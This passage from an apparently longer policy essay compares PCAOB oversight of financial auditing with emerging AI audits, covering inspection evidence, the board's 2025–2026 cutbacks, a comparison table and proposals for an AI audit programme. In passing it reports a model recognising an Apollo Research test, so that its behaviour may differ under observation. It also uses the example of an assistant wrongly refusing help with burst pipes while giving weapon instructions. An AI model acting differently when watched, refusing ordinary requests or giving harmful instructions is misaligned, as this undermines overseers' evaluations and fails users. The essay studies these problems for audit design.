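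Research on the effects of inspection is more favourable. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America, based on whether their countries admitted PCAOB inspectors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

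Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies for which inspections began at different times. Markets reacted more strongly to surprising profits once inspections had started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat, and the countries that excluded inspectors may have differed in other ways. Still, the two studies' findings are consistent. There is no comparable evidence yet for AI audits.

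### The PCAOB under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the firms he now oversees.

The SEC (2026) cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further reduction that still needs SEC approval. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says fiscal discipline and effective regulation complement each other.

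Enforcement has fallen much faster than the budget. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed audit cases in 2025 before Williams left and five after. In September 2026 the board also relaxed its new standard on firms' quality controls, which takes effect on 15 December (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026; Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) describes plans to close the office that represents investors.

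The board is still active. PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) records that in November the board warned 97 firms that they faced removal from the register, created five specialised enforcement units and proposed a permanent inspection programme for auditors of brokers. Logothetis says he wants a return to "the basics of ensuring audits are performed with rigor, integrity, and consistency".

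The PCAOB's leadership, budget and enforcement changed within a year, although the act that created it stayed in force. It is too early to conclude that American audits have become worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint an AI overseer's board. This would protect the overseer from some changes like the PCAOB's, provided that no single government also controlled its money.

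### The two kinds of audit compared

The table sets the American rules for listed companies against AI audits as they stand in December 2026.

| Feature | Audit of a listed company | AI audit | Could a programme copy it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Registration with the PCAOB, which can refuse | Usually the developer's choice; California's register starts in 2029 and tests nothing | Yes, for registration; tests of competence need accepted methods |
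| Payer | The company, through independent directors | Usually the developer; some assessors take no fee | Yes |
| Criteria | Public accounting rules the company didn't write | Often the developer's own framework | Only for narrow, precise claims |
| Access | Whatever the opinion requires; refusal can block the annual report | Whatever the contract allows; in Illinois, all materials reasonably necessary from 2028 | Partly; a real penalty for refusal needs a law |
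| Evidence from third parties | Replies direct from banks, customers and lawyers | Rare | Yes, where a third party has the facts |
| Materiality | An error that would matter to a reasonable investor | No agreed threshold | Only claim by claim |
| Opinion | Unqualified, qualified, adverse or disclaimer | No standard wording | Yes |
| Oversight | PCAOB inspections under the SEC | No equivalent | File-keeping and repeat audits now; full inspection needs standards |
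| Liability | Investors can sue; regulators can fine or bar | Mostly contracts and general law | Needs standards and probably a law |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial auditors check accounts against rules that neither they nor the company wrote. Two accountants may disagree about what a factory is worth, but both know which rules apply. Under the Illinois act, auditors measure a developer against its own framework. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria. This would stop the developer from choosing an easy test, but the auditor would both set the criteria and judge against them, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

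Accounts also cover a period that has ended, so a company's sales for 2026 don't change while the auditor examines them. But an AI company can replace a model or a system prompt the day after the audit.

When a company sells securities, its auditor can write to the banks managing the sale that it knows of no sign of certain changes since the last accounts. The auditor can say this only within 135 days of the last period it audited or reviewed, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026). The PCAOB has proposed replacing this fixed limit with one tied to the company's next filing deadline. Ruiz's provisional findings serve a similar purpose between full tests, but 135 days would be far too long for a product that changes every fortnight.

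Financial auditors measure errors in money, so they can add an error in stock to an error in sales and compare the total with a materiality threshold, such as $5 million. Auditors of AI systems have no common unit. If an assistant wrongly refuses to help four customers with burst pipes and also gives one person instructions for a weapon, they cannot add those failures together. Materiality for an AI system therefore depends on the type of harm, and for the worst harms a single failure may be material.

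An AI model may behave differently when it is being audited. Managers can make their accounts look better before a financial audit, but the accounts don't change in response to the auditor's inspection. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, the model's reasoning often showed signs that it had recognised the test. Financial auditing has no method for evidence that changes under observation, so AI auditors will have to develop their own.

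The evidence in an AI audit can also be dangerous. Financial auditors rarely need to handle anything hazardous, but an AI auditor may need a version of the system with its safeguards turned off. If the auditor lost control of that version, people with no connection to the audit firm or the developer could be harmed.

For such work, nuclear power or aviation may be a better guide than accounting. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit regimes, including the one for listed companies. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the potential harm to others was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, government bodies help design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee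 the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. Large jurisdictions such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this.

The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure how well the auditing works. A public body can also lose control of a test, as AISI did in July 2026. But a public body has no client to please, and it can more easily handle secrets that a government would never give to a private firm.

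### What the comparison's defenders reply

Brundage and colleagues look to financial auditing, among other industries, for institutions that let outsiders examine confidential material and publish a conclusion people trust, not for methods of testing a model. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, so confidentiality alone can't justify refusing an AI audit. This is a good reply to a developer that wants to keep auditors out altogether, but it doesn't show that an audit firm can safely hold a hazardous model.

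The history of accounting also weakens the argument that standards must come first. Congress required audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public in the 1930s, when the profession had few written rules, and audit failures such as the one at McKesson & Robbins showed what the rules should contain. Some basic questions are still open. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that one board member asked for views on whether the PCAOB should formally define audit quality, more than twenty years after Congress created the board.

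AI auditors might never start if they had to wait for complete standards. But investors in McKesson & Robbins lost money before financial auditors learned what their standards lacked, and if AI auditors learn about gaps in their standards for biological weapons risks the same way, it could lead to deaths. A reasonable compromise is to start now with claims precise enough to check, such as whether a developer tested a model before release, and to avoid general opinions that a model is safe.

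### What a programme can copy now

The four kinds of opinion would be useful immediately. Suppose the insurer lets Ruiz see its approval records for every month except January. She could qualify her opinion by saying that, except for January, handlers approved every refusal in time. If the insurer withheld all the records, she would disclaim an opinion on approvals. She would give an adverse opinion only if the evidence showed the claim was wrong. A regulator could then tell a failed audit from one the company had obstructed.

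Financial auditors normally give one opinion on the accounts as a whole. That wouldn't suit Ruiz, because late approvals don't make the assistant's answers about stolen bicycles less reliable. The programme should therefore ban overall grades.

A developer can also let independent directors choose its auditor, as listed companies do. Under the White House accord, the outside assessor's findings already go to an independent board committee, which could also hire the assessor and agree its fee. The auditor would still want to keep the client, but the managers whose safety work is being audited would no longer make the hiring decision. The programme can rotate the people who lead the audit every few years without changing the firm, and forbid the firm from selling advice to the developer it audits.

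Direct confirmation needs more thought, because an AI company has no obvious equivalent of a bank. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider could tell the auditor how much computing it used each month, which would help check a claim that there were no secret training runs. A developer that owns its data centres could offer only its own records, though its electricity supplier could provide a rough check. In the insurer's case, Ruiz should get replies directly from the company that posts the refusal letters, which could give its dispatch times, and from the model's developer, which could confirm which version it served.

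Audit firms should keep files complete enough for another auditor to follow, even though AI auditing has no equivalent of the PCAOB. A programme could also copy the PCAOB's 12-month rule, keeping an auditor's weaknesses private for a year while it fixes them and publishing them if it doesn't. However, relying parties should learn immediately of any weakness that affects a conclusion already in use.

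The features that depend on a shared definition of good work will take longer. An inspector can't mark an audit as deficient without a standard for how much testing is enough. Auditors can't test a company less for having good safeguards until someone has measured how much protection those safeguards give.

Liability also depends on standards. If Ruiz's firm missed a fault and a customer sued, the court would ask what a careful AI auditor would have done, and expert witnesses could give very different answers. Strict liability might then drive small firms out of the market, because insurers would struggle to price the risk. Until standards exist, a programme can hold auditors liable for misconduct that is easier to define, such as inventing test results, hiding a conflict of interest or claiming to have examined a system they never saw.
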